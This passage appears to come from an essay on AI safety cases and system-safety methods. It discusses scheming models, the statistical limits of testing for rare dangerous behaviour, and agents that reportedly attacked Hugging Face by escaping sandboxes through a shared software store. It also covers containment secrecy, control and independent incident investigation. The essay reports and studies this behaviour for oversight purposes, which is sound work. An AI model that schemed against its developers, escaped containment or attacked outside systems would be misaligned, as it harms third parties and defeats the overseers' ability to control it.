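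*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that other industries have used safety cases to justify deployment. Starting them earlier for AI is a real change. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage in testing, so a safety case that began with deployment would have come too late.

An earlier proposal, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), suggests first arguing that no subsystem, such as an agent and the program monitoring it, is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone. The developer then has to identify how subsystems could cause such an outcome together, and argue that this is unlikely too. OpenAI needed this second step, because examining one sandbox at a time could have made the July test look safe. An analyst who took it would have looked for what all of the sandboxes shared, which was the software store.

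A developer may still be unable to make the argument convincing. Greenblatt pointed out in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025) that an 80 percent chance that a model isn't scheming (secretly working against its developers) is different from being very confident in 80 percent of possible situations. Suppose a developer is 80 percent confident that a model isn't scheming, and a regulator requires 99 percent. If tests could reliably distinguish scheming models from harmless ones, about 80 percent of such models would pass. If both kinds gave the same test results, the developer would remain 80 percent confident and no model would pass.

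Rare problems are also hard to find by testing. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, but in ten million tasks of ordinary use it would happen about 100 times. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* reports that Joshua Clymer values safety cases partly because they made him think about problems of this kind, but warns that asking people to argue for safety encourages motivated reasoning. A company could reduce that risk by paying a second team to argue that the model is dangerous and by publishing both arguments. That team could use STPA, whose loss scenarios Mylius recommends for checking what a safety case has left out.

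### Shared constraints and conflicting priorities

Much system safety work would be useful whichever AI risks a person worries about. The same constraints and feedback could protect families from a benefits agency's software and protect outsiders from an AI laboratory's agents.

| Constraint or feedback | Benefits office | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| An agent has only the access its task requires | It can't open unrelated families' files | It can't reach other companies' systems |
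| The agent can't alter the record of its actions | A family can find out why its payments stopped | Investigators can trust the transcripts |
| An agreed warning stops the system | Repayment demands stop while staff look for the cause | Training stops before a model learns to exploit the gap |
| Outsiders investigate serious incidents | Other offices learn about a fault in the same software | Other developers can check for the same behaviour |

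METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour by agents systematically and to investigate how training and deployment produced the worst cases, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. If the same reporting system also accepted reports from caseworkers and patients, investigators could notice when faults in a public service and a laboratory had the same origin.

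Different priorities would still compete for money and expertise. One of the LessWrong commenters notes from METR's report that METR used about $400,000 worth of computing, paid for by OpenAI, to study roughly one week of activity. People who lose a benefit because of a faulty model rarely get an investigation on that scale. A public body with one team of investigators would have to choose between a harm that is happening to thousands of people and one that might happen to everyone, and it could not use an STPA to decide.

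Secrecy also causes conflict. A laboratory that fears theft or escape has good reason to limit who knows how its containment works. But people harmed by a system need disclosure to challenge it, and outside researchers need access to find faults the developer missed, as they did with the hospital algorithm. An independent investigator with full access and a duty to publish the causes, but not the technical details of an attack, could partly meet both needs.

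The hardest conflict is over who should have control. Barrett and colleagues' intelligence agency might direct, correct and stop its chat-monitoring agents at any time, so by the usual definitions it would not have lost control of them. But the people whose chats it reads could still suffer the kind of harm Dobbe studies, and better control over the agents would make the agency more effective at causing that harm.
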